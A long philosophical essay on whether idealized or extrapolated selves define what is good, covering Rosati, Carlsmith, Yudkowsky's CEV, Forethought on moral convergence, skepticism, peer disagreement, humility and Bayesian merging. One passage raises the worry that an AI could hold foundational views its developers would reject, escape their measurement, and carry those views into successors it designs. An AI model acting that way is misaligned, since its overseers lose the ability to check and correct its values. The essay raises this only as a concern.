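Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind these accounts as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead. She objects that people cannot gain all this information and otherwise stay the same. What someone can appreciate depends on their temperament and concerns, so these would also have to change for them to appreciate everything. The informed self may then be so different that it is unclear why its wishes should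 decide what is good for the original person.

Suppose Fred is shy and wants to know what political life is like for someone who thrives on it. He would have to become such a person for a while. If he then recommends politics, the advice may suit the person he has become better than it suits the shy Fred.

The objection is serious because much of the appeal of full-information accounts comes from the link between the adviser and the person. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1996) states the underlying intuition that the standards for judging someone's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals. The more a theory improves the adviser, the harder it is to keep the adviser's standards from becoming alien to the person.

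Gwern's outline includes several replies. Beaulieu argues in a thesis that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate many viewpoints, and that people should welcome the changes that information makes to their desires. Anton Tupa argues in another thesis that an adviser can judge a life accurately from facts about what it is like, without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. If Tupa is right, Fred's adviser could understand politics and remain shy.

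Sobel adds that a good isn't necessarily alien to a person just because they don't want it yet. Someone who has never tried butter pecan ice cream might love it, and travelers happily ask locals which restaurants are good. This argument is convincing at short distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, but less so when the person would find the adviser's wishes incomprehensible.

A theory could also require less information. Gwern quotes Murphy's suggestion that such a theory might avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. An extrapolation that stopped at medium distance would be one example. Someone would still have to decide which information to leave out, and that decision could change the answer.

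### Carlsmith on circular and indeterminate ideals

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, raised a more general problem while examining the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. On this view, the right kind of reflection creates the answer rather than discovering one that already exists.

Idealization would cause little trouble for a machine whose programmers had written "maximize paperclips" into a fixed part of its code. Extra knowledge would help it make paperclips, and anyone could check that its goal had stayed the same. Humans have no such fixed part, and their desires, habits and intuitions often conflict. Idealization is supposed to turn these into coherent values, but brainwashing can also produce coherent values, so the theory has to explain which procedures count as ideal.

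Facts alone don't seem to settle what ideal reflection includes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on him. After reading it, he would say it had shown him a better way to live, but now he regards that change as corruption. He could know everything about the book and its effects and still not know whether ideal reflection includes reading it. The order in which he reads things may also matter, even if he eventually reads everything.

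The person's present preferences could decide which procedure to use, but those preferences may conflict too. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote on them by the best rule. If people's present preferences about reflection can't be mistaken, someone who wants to stop asking questions early gets an ideal self who is permanently ignorant.

Using the person's idealized preferences instead makes the account circular, because someone must first say how to idealize them. Requiring that a procedure produce a person who approves of it doesn't help much, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop idealizing. If ten copies of him thinking for a thousand years would define what is good for him, he asks why a hundred copies thinking for longer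 would not define it better.

He still sees a use for idealized selves. Different procedures might lead to similar answers, or at least agree on a good deal. Hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat doing so as a mistake. But he rejects the hope that one ideal self has final authority. He thinks people must partly choose who to become, using their possible selves as advisers. Someone whose ideal selves all turned out to be villains could still reject their advice.

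Carlsmith's argument is strong against the claim that one idealized self defines what is good. It is weaker against using extrapolation as a practical tool, because an AI could try many reasonable procedures and act where they agree. Carlsmith distinguishes a procedure worth deferring to from one that defines value. But the AI would still need a list of reasonable procedures, and whoever wrote that list would face the problem of the novel.

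### What it means for a humble person to choose

If no earlier fact determines what Fred should value, he can't be wrong about it in the way he was wrong about the diamond. He might then seem to have nothing to be humble about.

Suppose Fred decides that people not yet born count as much as the living. He could still go wrong in several ways. He may have misunderstood what this view would require of him, or adopted it to impress his friends and mistaken that motive for conviction. He may also be wrong that the matter was his to choose, because there might be a moral fact about the unborn or his other commitments might already settle the question.

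When Fred makes a humble choice, he therefore commits to it and acts on it but remains willing to reconsider it for reasons like these. He can say "I have decided" without claiming that anyone who decided otherwise made an error. His choice gives an AI a determinate value, at least for now. It may do little to bring different people's values together, since someone who chose differently has no obvious reason to change their mind after learning of Fred's choice.

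If choosing partly creates Fred's values, a choice that an AI predicts he would make in a simulated future does not automatically commit the actual Fred. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this problem. He describes his own moral thinking as chipping away at a question while waiting for a good idea, and he intends CEV to extrapolate that process. He also warns that people cannot ask their volitions for an answer if that is "the only answering procedure" they know. CEV would therefore simulate people making their decisions. But if those decisions could go several ways, running the simulation once would show only one outcome.

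### Walkers who have gone ten meters

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that reflection would bring people's views closer together, even though their existing agreement about many things might suggest it would. The essay examines whether, under reasonably favorable conditions, most people with power would come to hold an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

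Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but partly because these help with almost any goal. Some people think only pleasant experience matters for well-being, while others think people should get what they prefer. Both groups favor curing disease, but with much better technology, the first might want to create undifferentiated bliss, which would leave people with few preferences to satisfy. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after the United States government had pressed the church to end it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

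The essay argues that people have done very little moral reflection so far. It compares them to two people who start at the same spot and walk 10 meters. Whatever directions they choose, they will still be close together, but their closeness is little evidence of where they would be after 100 miles. If their straight paths differed by only one degree, they would be about 1.7 miles apart by then.

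Forethought also describes reflection as partly a random walk, and a toy model shows what this assumes. Let a person's view on some moral question be a number *x*. Everyone starts at 0, and each stage of reflection adds an independent random step *e* with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

*x*(next) = *x*(now) + *e*

After *n* stages, the typical gap between two people is √(2*n*), which is about 14 after 100 stages and 141 after 10,000. Now suppose that good arguments pull everyone toward the same point, so that each stage also removes 10% of a person's distance from it:

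*x*(next) = 0.9 × *x*(now) + *e*

The typical gap now levels off at √(2 / (1 − 0.81)), or about 3.2, however long people reflect. The effect of their starting positions fades, even if they start far apart.

After one stage, both models give the same typical gap of about 1.4, so present agreement is poor evidence for either. The analogy supports this part of Forethought's argument, but it doesn't show that people would diverge, because the walkers diverge only if nothing pulls them together.

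Forethought argues separately that no such pull exists if there are no moral facts independent of what people think. Two people who both became classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. They would also need to agree on how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions and how far to follow an argument. Forethought calls these open choices "free parameters" and sees no reason why everyone would make them the same way.

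This is a demanding test of convergence because Forethought assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements can lose much of that value. The argument is therefore stronger when an AI must decide what to build with a large share of the available resources than when it only has to prevent a disaster.

Disagreement might also be easier to live with than this suggests. Forethought thinks that trade between people with different values is a more promising route to a very good future than general agreement. For example, one group could fill the Milky Way with a fairly conventional utopia while utilitarians used the other galaxies, and both would get most of what they wanted. Trade could replace convergence across people, but each person would still need to settle on what they want in order to trade well.

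### What might pull reflection together

Shared human psychology might lead people toward similar answers on reflection. Yudkowsky argues that people share hundreds of drives and a common emotional psychology, which they rarely notice because everyone they deal with has it too. Extrapolated people who kept these drives would probably still dislike pain and want company. Forethought replies that shared preferences are far too weak to settle the finer questions, and compares agreeing on them to two people picking the same needle from an "astronomical haystack". People might also use future technology to change their own nature, which would make agreement less likely.

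Both can be right about different questions. A shared dislike of pain could lead people to reject a future full of torture without helping them choose between kinds of happiness. Forethought finds it fairly implausible that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens and AIs, since whatever produced full agreement would have to be a feature of the world that might lead other minds to the same view. Human psychology may be enough, however, for rough agreement on what to avoid.

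Moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, would give a stronger reason to expect people to converge. Sobel discusses the philosopher David Enoch's comparison between reflection and reading a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. Likewise, if moral truths don't depend on reflection, better reflection should bring people closer to them from different starting points. Sobel's own reason for informing desires does not require moral truths, because his adviser only has to know what the options are like. But two advisers could know this equally well and still want different things.

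Even if moral realism is true, people who agree about morality might still want different things, and CEV extrapolates what people want. Forethought considers two possibilities. If moral beliefs necessarily motivate people, some may avoid learning truths that would require sacrifices. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, they may learn these truths and ignore them. Fred could become certain that all future people count equally and still want most of the planet's resources to go to his own grandchildren. Extrapolation would take account of a wish to be more impartial, but not everyone has that wish.

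Yudkowsky suspects that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different end points, though he allows that they might all lead to the same one. He says a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also affect the outcome. If there were several end points, the AI could survey them and consider what humane philosophers would think of them. If none stood out, he would accept any that gave people a good place to live. This is sensible if all the end points are acceptable, but the programmers would need a standard of acceptability that did not depend on which end point they reached.

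Some people who work on AI safety have a related worry about AI systems that reflect on people's behalf. An AI can test its skill at engineering or forecasting against results, but it has no comparable test for its views on foundational questions, such as what makes a belief rational or which kinds of reflection count as progress. A system could excel at everything its developers can measure and still start with views on these questions that the developers would reject on reflection. It might then use those views to design its successors.

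Suppose an AI promises to do whatever the wisest version of its early self would have wanted, and defines that version partly by its early method for assigning probabilities. If it later decides that the method was mistaken, the promise still ties it to that method. An AI asked to extrapolate its developers' views on how to assign probabilities would have the same difficulty, because it would first need to know what counts as an improvement in their thinking. Early attitudes could therefore fix where reflection ends, though the argument doesn't establish how often this would happen.

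### What humility adds

All these difficulties would arise for confident people too, but humility can make them worse by widening the range of answers reflection might reach. If Fred is confident, he may stop after a few books and keep roughly the same views as his neighbors, whereas if he is humble, he takes strange views seriously and keeps reading, so his views move farther from those everyone started with.

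This widens the range only if there is no strong common pull, which would make the longer walk take Fred closer to other people, and if the arguments he meets can move him in different directions depending on their order. If he merely keeps more options in mind and gives the unusual ones very little weight, his practical conclusions may barely change.

Humility can also narrow the range if Fred learns where a different reading order would have led him. Suppose one order would leave him with a credence of 0.9 that the unborn count as much as the living, and another would leave him at 0.1. If each version of Fred learns about the other and moves a quarter of the way toward the other's credence, they will be at 0.7 and 0.3. A second exchange will bring them to 0.6 and 0.4, and further exchanges will bring both closer to 0.5.

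The two routes now agree, but only because Fred would be unsure on either one, so the AI still lacks a clear answer about the unborn. The result is more useful when most routes lead to similar answers. If nine out of ten led to 0.9 and one led to 0.1, a Fred who weighted them equally would settle at 0.82.

This narrowing can happen only if Fred can find out where the other routes lead and has some reason to care. Real people rarely can find out, but an AI could include such forecasts in what his extrapolated self knows. If there is a moral fact about the unborn, the other Freds' conclusions may be evidence about it, although philosophers dispute how much weight to give the views of equally good reasoners. If the answer is partly a choice, a different choice is not evidence of a mistake, but Fred might still dislike holding a view that depended on which book he happened to open first. Or he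 might not mind, just as people love their hometowns while knowing they would have loved another town had they grown up there.

Finally, the possible Freds need similar views about which routes to count. An altruistic Fred may think the egoist novel corrupted the Fred who read it, and the egoist may think the altruist is naive. Each can sincerely give weight to every route he considers sound and still keep his own answer. Greater humility might make them doubt their reasons for dismissing each other, but they would need a standard for judging those reasons, and their different reading may have given them different standards too.

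## Philosophical arguments for and against suspending judgment

Fred could suspend judgment, possibly for the rest of his life, if different books would lead him to conflicting answers about people not yet born and he has no standard for choosing between those answers. Some ancient skeptics recommended suspending judgment on nearly every question, and some modern arguments about disagreement seem to lead to the same attitude.

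### Living as a skeptic

Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, left the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonian skepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, a Pyrrhonian skeptic is skilled at finding an equal and opposing argument for every argument. If the skeptic heard a case for counting the unborn equally, he would look for an equally persuasive case against it. Once the two sides balanced, he would suspend judgment, and tranquillity would eventually follow.

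The skeptic leaves open whether the question has an answer. *Why Suspend Judging?* (Friedman 2017) quotes a passage in which Sextus distinguishes the skeptics, who "are still investigating", from philosophers who think they have discovered the truth and others who assert that nobody can grasp it. Their position is humbler than claiming to know that moral knowledge is impossible. However, someone who can counter any argument with an equal one, as a skilled debater can defend either side of a motion, will suspend judgment however good the original argument was. If extrapolation gave Fred this skill, his indecision would be poor evidence that the considerations were really balanced.

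Ancient critics objected that a skeptic could not act. Someone with no view on whether bread is food or poison seems to have no reason to eat it. Sextus replied that skeptics go by how things appear to them, without holding that things really are that way. They perceive and think as nature equips them to, eat when they feel hungry, follow the laws and customs of their country, and practice the crafts they have learned. Critics also said that if a tyrant ordered a skeptic to do something unspeakable, the skeptic would have to obey or refuse, and so would have to judge one of these better. Sextus answered that the skeptic would perhaps choose by the laws and customs he grew up with.

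Scholars disagree about how strange this life would be. Novo Scriptorium's *Ancient Skepticism* (2018) cites Michael Frede's suggestion that it might be rather ordinary, and cites Myles Burnyeat and Jonathan Barnes on whether anyone could live without belief. If the life is ordinary, Fred could suspend judgment about moral theory and still have everyday preferences for an AI to follow. If he had no beliefs, he would have only impulses and habits, and it is doubtful that an AI acting on these would give him what he wants.

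*Mediterranean peoples* (Harland, 2022) presents passages in which Sextus uses ethnographic reports to show how much ancestral customs vary between peoples. Egyptians, for example, married their sisters, which Greeks considered forbidden. Sextus treats such differences as a reason to suspend judgment about which practices are really right, but he also lets custom guide the skeptic's conduct. Two skeptics from different countries could therefore both suspend judgment on a contested moral question and still act in opposite ways.

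If extrapolated people all suspended judgment and lived by custom, they would converge in their judgments but not in what they wanted an AI to do. Those raised in a society that saves for later generations would want to save, and those raised in one that doesn't would want to spend. An extrapolated person from a slave society might suspend judgment about slavery and go on living by its laws, so extrapolation would preserve a custom it was supposed to correct. Feeling might sometimes oppose custom, as when a slave owner pities a slave, but a skeptic has no further principle for deciding which to follow. Custom also offers little help with options that no society has encountered.

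### Suspension as an interest in the answer

Friedman observes that suspending judgment takes more than having no belief. Someone who has never thought about whether the unborn count equally has no belief about it, but has not suspended judgment either. Friedman argues that suspension is an attitude toward a question. People suspend judgment about *whether* it will rain, whereas they believe *that* it will.

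Her main claim is that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. To be inquiring, they must have the question on their agenda, so that they aim to resolve it and are at least somewhat alert to information that bears on it, but they need not be actively looking for the answer. A detective and a trash collector might pick up the same items at a crime scene, but only the detective is inquiring into who committed the crime, because only the detective aims to find out.

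If this is right, an extrapolated Fred who suspends judgment still gives an AI some guidance. He wants to know whether the unborn count equally, so he has a reason to want the AI to preserve the relevant evidence and people's ability to keep thinking about the question. He also has a reason to object to anything that would make the answer useless by the time he found it, such as using up everything that later generations would need. This supports the caution in CEV about irreversible acts, though waiting also has drawbacks.

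Friedman's account also makes it hard to say when extrapolation should end. If Fred still suspends judgment after supposedly ideal reflection, then on this account he is still inquiring. Either the AI stopped the process too early, or no amount of reflection would have been enough.

Some philosophers deny that suspending judgment always involves inquiry. A historian with no opinion on whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died seems to have suspended judgment, even if she thinks the question is unanswerable and doesn't try to answer it. Wagner (2024) describes suspension as committing oneself to indecision, and argues that people can do this in several ways that relate differently to inquiry. An AI that predicts Fred will suspend judgment also needs to predict in which way. If he is still looking for an answer, he probably wants the question kept open, but if he has given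 up, he may prefer the AI to proceed by some other rule.

In *Suspensive Wronging*, Ranalli argues that people can wrong others by staying undecided about certain questions that concern them. For example, if a slave owner carefully suspends judgment about whether the people he owns are his equals, they have a complaint against him even if he never concludes that they are not.

### Suspension, a credence of 0.5 and a range of credences

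Other accounts try to explain suspension in terms of degrees of belief. Friedman lists two that she does not adopt. One identifies suspension with a middling credence, such as 0.5. The other identifies it with a "mushy" credence, a range such as 0.3 to 0.7 in which no single value expresses the person's confidence.

These attitudes can affect the same choice differently. In the earlier case of an AI that controls a reserve of fuel, suppose that burning the fuel now would be worth 4 units to living people, and saving it would be worth 10 units to people not yet born. Those 10 units count in full if the unborn matter equally and, for simplicity, count for nothing if they do not. Suppose also that Fred accepts these figures and prefers the option with the higher expected value.

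- **Credence of 0.5:** Saving has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5, which beats 4. Fred ranks saving first, although he considers the moral claim no more likely to be true than false.
- **Range from 0.3 to 0.7:** Saving is worth between 3 and 7. It beats burning at every credence above 0.4 and loses at every credence below it, so the range gives no ranking. A range from 0.5 to 0.8 would favor saving throughout.
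- **Suspension alone:** Fred has no number to put into the calculation. He can rank the options only if the moral claim makes no difference to their order. If saving the fuel were also worth 5 units to the living, for instance because it kept their air clean, it would be better whether or not the claim was true.

Once the values are agreed, someone with a single credence about an unanswered question can rank any two options. Someone with a range of credences can rank some pairs, and someone who only suspends judgment can rank only those pairs whose order does not depend on the answer.

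Suspension differs from a credence of 0.5 in two other ways. Suppose Fred has no idea whether well-being consists of pleasure, satisfied preferences or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. If the three theories exclude one another, he can suspend judgment about each, but he cannot give each a credence of 0.5, because the total would exceed 1. Weak evidence also affects the two attitudes differently. A slight argument for the unborn might move Fred from 0.5 to 0.51, making him lean toward them. If he had suspended judgment, he could acknowledge the same argument and remain undecided. A range of credences is more like suspension in this respect, because moving from 0.3–0.7 to 0.31–0.71 still leaves the fuel unranked.

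A person might suspend judgment about a claim and still have a credence in it. A juror can be 80% confident that the accused is guilty and still neither accept nor reject the charge. If Fred's suspension were like the juror's, an AI could act on his credence without waiting for him to make up his mind. Suspension is a serious obstacle only when Fred also thinks that no number, or no narrow range of numbers, would describe his view accurately.

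### When equally able people disagree

One modern argument for suspending judgment is based on disagreement. Suppose two people watch a close horse race, and each considers the other an equally good judge. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that when they learn they disagree, each should think the other equally likely to be right. He calls this the equal weight view. Philosophers use the broader term "conciliatory" for views on which people should move toward the opinions of equals who disagree with them.

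His argument first assumes the opposite, that it is reasonable to be 70% confident of being right whenever the two disagree. After a long series of races, either of them could then conclude, without checking any results, that they had been right in most of the disputes and were therefore the better judge. But merely disagreeing with someone is not evidence of being the better judge. The same reasoning applies to people who evaluate arguments rather than horses.

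The equal weight view allows people to give some opinions less weight than others. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends work out their shares of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. The friend who got $28 can reasonably favor her own answer, because before doing the sums she would have expected anyone who got such an absurd figure to be the one who was wrong. In Elga's exact formulation, a person's confidence that they are right should equal how likely they would have thought this, before thinking the issue through, given the circumstances in which the disagreement arose. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging, and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen likewise holds that people should assess an opponent's reliability independently of their own initial reasoning about the disputed matter.

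On the equal weight view, two peers who are equally confident of opposite answers should both move to the middle. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, quotes Richard Feldman's conclusion that such cases call for suspension of judgment. But Kelly points out that the equal weight view makes better sense when applied to credences. An agnostic with a credence of 0.5 that God exists and an atheist with a credence of 0.1 should meet at 0.3, which is not neutral. If two people held a moral claim at 0.9 and a third held it at 0.1, equal weighting would bring all three to about 0.63. Disagreement with peers therefore leads to neutrality mainly when the two sides are balanced, and repeated averaging can sometimes bring a whole group to one credence.

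### Whether the original arguments still count

Kelly rejects the equal weight view. His alternative is the total evidence view, in which what people should believe after discovering a disagreement depends on everything they know, including the arguments they started with.

Suppose the arguments about the unborn support a credence of 0.2. Ann weighs them well and arrives at 0.2, while Carl weighs them badly and arrives at 0.8. If each gives the other's opinion equal weight, they both end up at 0.5, even though the arguments supported Ann's answer. As Stewart Cohen explains in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, Kelly's challenge is that the original arguments can break the apparent symmetry between peers and justify one of them in giving extra weight to her own opinion. Cohen still thinks something close to the equal weight view must be right.

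The difficulty with Kelly's position is that Carl also believes the arguments favor him. If both try to follow it, both may hold firm, Ann because she has reasoned well and Carl because he mistakenly thinks he has. Kelly can say that only Ann is reasonable, but neither Ann nor Carl can tell this from how convincing their own reasoning seems.

Kelly also questions whether each body of evidence supports exactly one credence. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.7 and another's is slightly lower, and both recognize that either is a reasonable response to the evidence. It seems odd to insist that they adjust their credences. Defenders of the equal weight view can justify the adjustment by adopting the uniqueness thesis, which holds that a body of evidence makes only one level of confidence in any claim rational. Kelly finds this thesis too strict, and it seems especially doubtful for moral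 claims if values are partly a matter of choice. If the thesis is false, humble people could reasonably keep somewhat different credences even after perfect reflection.

If the equal weight view is correct, an AI could work out what credences people should end up with from their current credences and whom each counts as a peer, without judging any moral arguments itself. If Kelly is correct, the AI would also need to know how strong the arguments were. Its designers would then have to supply a standard for good moral reasoning, or trust the extrapolated people to recognize good reasoning.

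### Keeping one's convictions

Thoughtful people disagree about most interesting moral and political questions. If everyone had to give equal weight to all of these people's opinions, it seems nobody could keep any controversial conviction. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and denies that the equal weight view leads to it.

He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights belong in a correct ethical theory. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be mistaken if they disagree about it. Ann may consider Beth intelligent, but she doesn't count her as a peer on this subject,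 so the equal weight view doesn't require her to meet Beth halfway.

One objection is that Ann has no right to assume she is correct about the related questions. She could instead treat the whole cluster as one large disagreement, set aside her views on all of it, and ask how reliable Beth is. Elga replies that this would remove so much of Ann's moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability on these questions. Ann might still think highly of Beth's mathematics, but she would have set aside her views about which abilities make someone good at ethics. The equal weight view then does not determine how Ann should respond to the larger disagreement.

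This protects Ann's convictions, but it makes conciliation less useful for bringing people together, because people will mostly count as peers those who already agree with them. Elga adds that they should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He also says the view often requires people to change their opinions much more than they do, because friends who broadly agree still differ on particular questions. But two groups could follow his advice perfectly and remain far apart. If Beth has been wrong often enough by Ann's standards, the view even requires Ann to become more confident when Beth disagrees with her.

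### Disagreement about disagreement

The equal weight view is controversial, so it seems to require its defenders to doubt it. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, remarks that the view is hard to believe because not everyone believes it. A philosopher with a credence of 0.9 in the view who met a peer with a credence of 0.1 would have to move to 0.5, and could no longer confidently recommend it.

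Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes a fully conciliatory view, because such a view can give incoherent advice. He defends a partly conciliatory view, on which people should shift toward opposing opinions on many matters, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exception is justified because nobody can coherently follow one method of forming opinions while also following its advice to adopt a conflicting method. Similarly, a consumer magazine could not coherently recommend one toaster while also recommending that readers follow a rival magazine that preferred another.

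Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that this defense fails and the exception remains arbitrary. Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, argues that conciliatory views will permanently undermine themselves and that philosophers should probably abandon them. *More hope for conciliationism* notes that the conciliatory view has drawn mostly negative attention since it was introduced, which is awkward for philosophers who want people to defer to their peers. Still, a rule can be correct even if the available evidence doesn't justify much confidence in it. The objections are stronger against certainty about conciliation than against giving some weight to others' opinions, which even Kelly allows.

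Extrapolated people could also disagree about whether to revise their views in response to disagreement or keep them, and an AI could not use either policy to settle the matter without taking a side. Programmers could write Elga's exception into the procedure, but they would be deciding for everyone how a humble person responds to disagreement.

### Whether extrapolated people would be peers

Philosophers often define peers as people with the same evidence and equal ability to assess it. By that definition, extrapolated people would be much closer to being peers than any two actual people, because they would know roughly the same facts and the AI would have improved their thinking. An extrapolated Ann and Beth would agree about when a fetus begins to feel pain, if that can be discovered, and neither could dismiss the other as ignorant.

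They might still fail to be peers in Elga's sense, which also depends on whom each would expect to be right. If extrapolation removed most of their disagreements and left only abortion and a few related questions, each would have good reason to trust the other's judgment, and the equal weight view would require them to revise their views substantially. If they still disagreed about souls, rights and what makes someone good at ethics, the equal weight view would not determine whether or how far they should revise their views. Conciliation is therefore more useful among people who have nearly converged than for the deep disagreements that worry critics of CEV.

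The number of people who agree could also matter. Elga accepts that one person's opinion should count for little against those of 99 peers who have assessed a question independently. If each of the 99 had a 60% chance of being right, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. If billions of extrapolated people judged independently, even a modest majority might justify near certainty. But CEV extrapolates people who have grown up together and influenced one another, so their opinions would not be independent, and a billion people who had accepted the same bad argument would provide little more evidence than one.

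Similar questions arise between different versions of one person. Elga thinks that people should defer to their past or future selves only as far as they have reason to trust those selves' information and judgment. A religious conversion, or a philosophical idea that reorganizes a person's thinking, may leave the earlier and later selves with too little shared background to trust each other. He also notes that nobody should defer to an adviser unconditionally. If a normally reliable weather forecaster is confident that it will rain eggplants, we should conclude that she has gone crazy. Present-day Fred could reasonably react the same way to some reports of what his extrapolated self believes, and humility would not require him to accept them all.

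### Whether humility requires suspension

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines intellectual humility as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them. Owning a limitation means believing that one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility. For example, an intellectually humble person might admit that she has never heard of a book instead of nodding as if she had.

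On this account, humble people fall between arrogant people, who overlook their limitations, and servile people, who notice little else. Whitcomb and colleagues think it plausible that humble people would tend to hold each belief with the confidence their evidence merits, because they would notice when they were too confident or not confident enough and try to correct it. They present this as an unverified prediction.

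Underconfidence is therefore a mistake too, although not always a failure of humility. Suppose Fred has excellent reasons to think slavery wrong but suspends judgment because he keeps dwelling on the chance that he has reasoned badly. This is a failure of humility, because humility is a mean and he pays too much attention to his limitations. If he instead suspends judgment because he underrates his ability to reason, Whitcomb and colleagues would say that he lacks proper pride, the right attitude toward one's strengths. They give the example of a student who rarely speaks in class because she wrongly thinks she has nothing to offer, and it would be odd to tell her to become more humble.

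A fully consistent person who accurately recognized her limitations would also recognize her strengths, since the same fact can often be described as either. For example, a memory better than 95% of other people's is also worse than the remaining 5%'s. Extrapolation is supposed to remove such inconsistencies, so an extrapolated Fred should be less likely than the actual Fred to combine a fair view of his weaknesses with a poor view of his strengths.

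Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, built a questionnaire based on the limitations-owning account of intellectual humility. People who scored higher tended to be more open and more assertive. The correlation with assertiveness counts against the idea that humility generally makes people unwilling to take a position, though it does not establish that humble people judge moral questions well.

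So humility does not require suspending judgment on every question. Fred can be nearly certain that slavery is wrong and remain humble, provided his reasons are as strong as he thinks. He may find that the considerations about the unborn balance, or that he can't weigh them on a common scale. That inability is a limitation, and owning it could mean refusing to give a credence of 0.7 just because a number would be convenient for an AI. But to be humble, he would also have to care about the limitation. Whitcomb and colleagues describe a student who freely admits that he can't do logic or write an essay but doesn't mind, and they deny that he is humble. Fred would be much like that student if he declared the question too hard and lost interest in the people it concerned.

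## Mathematical results on agreement among reasoners who stay open to revision

A humble person can hold some moral views firmly, but someone who keeps listening to new arguments might also keep changing their mind, and two such people might never agree. Statisticians and economists have studied this possibility using idealized reasoners who revise their credences by a fixed rule. In the simplest model, reasoners who never stop listening still approach the same answer. The model's assumptions are reasonable for coin tosses but harder to justify for moral arguments.

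### Becoming surer while staying open

The fixed rule is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds on a claim are a person's credence that it is true divided by their credence that it is false, so a credence of 0.8 gives odds of 4 and a credence of 0.2 gives odds of 1/4. When the person finds new evidence, they multiply:

new odds = old odds × (chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of finding it if the claim is false)

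Statisticians call the fraction in parentheses the likelihood ratio.

Suppose Ann starts with a credence of 0.2 that people not yet born count as much as the living, and Carl starts at 0.8. Both then read six arguments, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true. Six doublings multiply their odds by 64:

- **Ann:** 1/4 × 64 = 16, which is a credence of 16/17, or about 0.94.
- **Carl:** 4 × 64 = 256, which is a credence of 256/257, or about 0.996.

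Ann and Carl start 0.6 apart and end less than 0.06 apart. Neither is certain, and six equally strong arguments on the other side would take both back to where they started. After 20 supporting arguments, Ann would be at about 0.999996, still below 1. So their views can each settle over time and move closer together while both remain willing to revise their answer, and at each stage they have an answer that an AI could use.

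The rule can't move anyone who starts at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. To avoid this, some philosophers propose a norm called regularity, which forbids giving any coherent hypothesis a probability of zero. Greco (2025) concludes in *Humility and Complexity* that regularity is a poor model of humility in humans. Only a perfect reasoner who already saw every logical consequence of every claim could follow it, and humble people recognize that they are not such reasoners. In *Humble Epistemology*, de Canson defends a weaker norm under the name of humility.

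Greco's point about logic also applies to the example, because a perfect reasoner would already know every valid argument about the unborn, so reading one would not change their credence. Ann and Carl treat arguments as if they were observations. This is reasonable for people with limited reasoning ability, but the standard theory does not cover it.

The example also assumes that the six arguments are largely independent. If they all rest on the same premise, they may deserve little more weight than one, and a single doubling takes Ann only to 0.33 and Carl to 0.89. The example further assumes that it makes sense to ask how often an argument would turn up if the claim were true. If people partly choose their values, it is hard to see why arguments for the unborn would be more common if the claim were true than if it were false.

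Finally, Ann and Carl have to read the arguments the same way. One argument might be that future people could outnumber the living by billions to one. Ann takes this as a reason to care about them. Carl thinks that if future people counted equally, their claims would outweigh all those of the living, and he takes this as a sign that the principle is wrong. If Carl reads all six arguments the opposite way from Ann, his odds fall from 4 to 4/64, a credence of about 0.06. Ann is at 0.94, so they have changed sides and are farther apart than when they began, even though both followed Bayes' rule and stayed open to revision throughout.

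### What merging requires

In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about when the forecasts of two such reasoners come together. Let P be the probabilities Ann gives to everything she might ever observe, and Q the probabilities Carl gives. Their condition is that Carl does not rule out anything Ann considers possible. In symbols, for every event D,

if Q(D) = 0, then P(D) = 0.

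Mathematicians call this absolute continuity of P with respect to Q. Now let Ann and Carl see the same observations x₁, x₂, and so on up to xₜ. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the result, the largest difference between their forecasts then shrinks to zero:

sup |P(D | x₁, …, xₜ) − Q(D | x₁, …, xₜ)| → 0 as t → ∞, with P-probability 1.

Here "sup" means the largest gap over all events D about later observations. In words, Ann is certain that she and Carl will eventually make nearly the same forecasts about all observations still to come. If Ann also rules out nothing that Carl considers possible, Carl is certain of this too.

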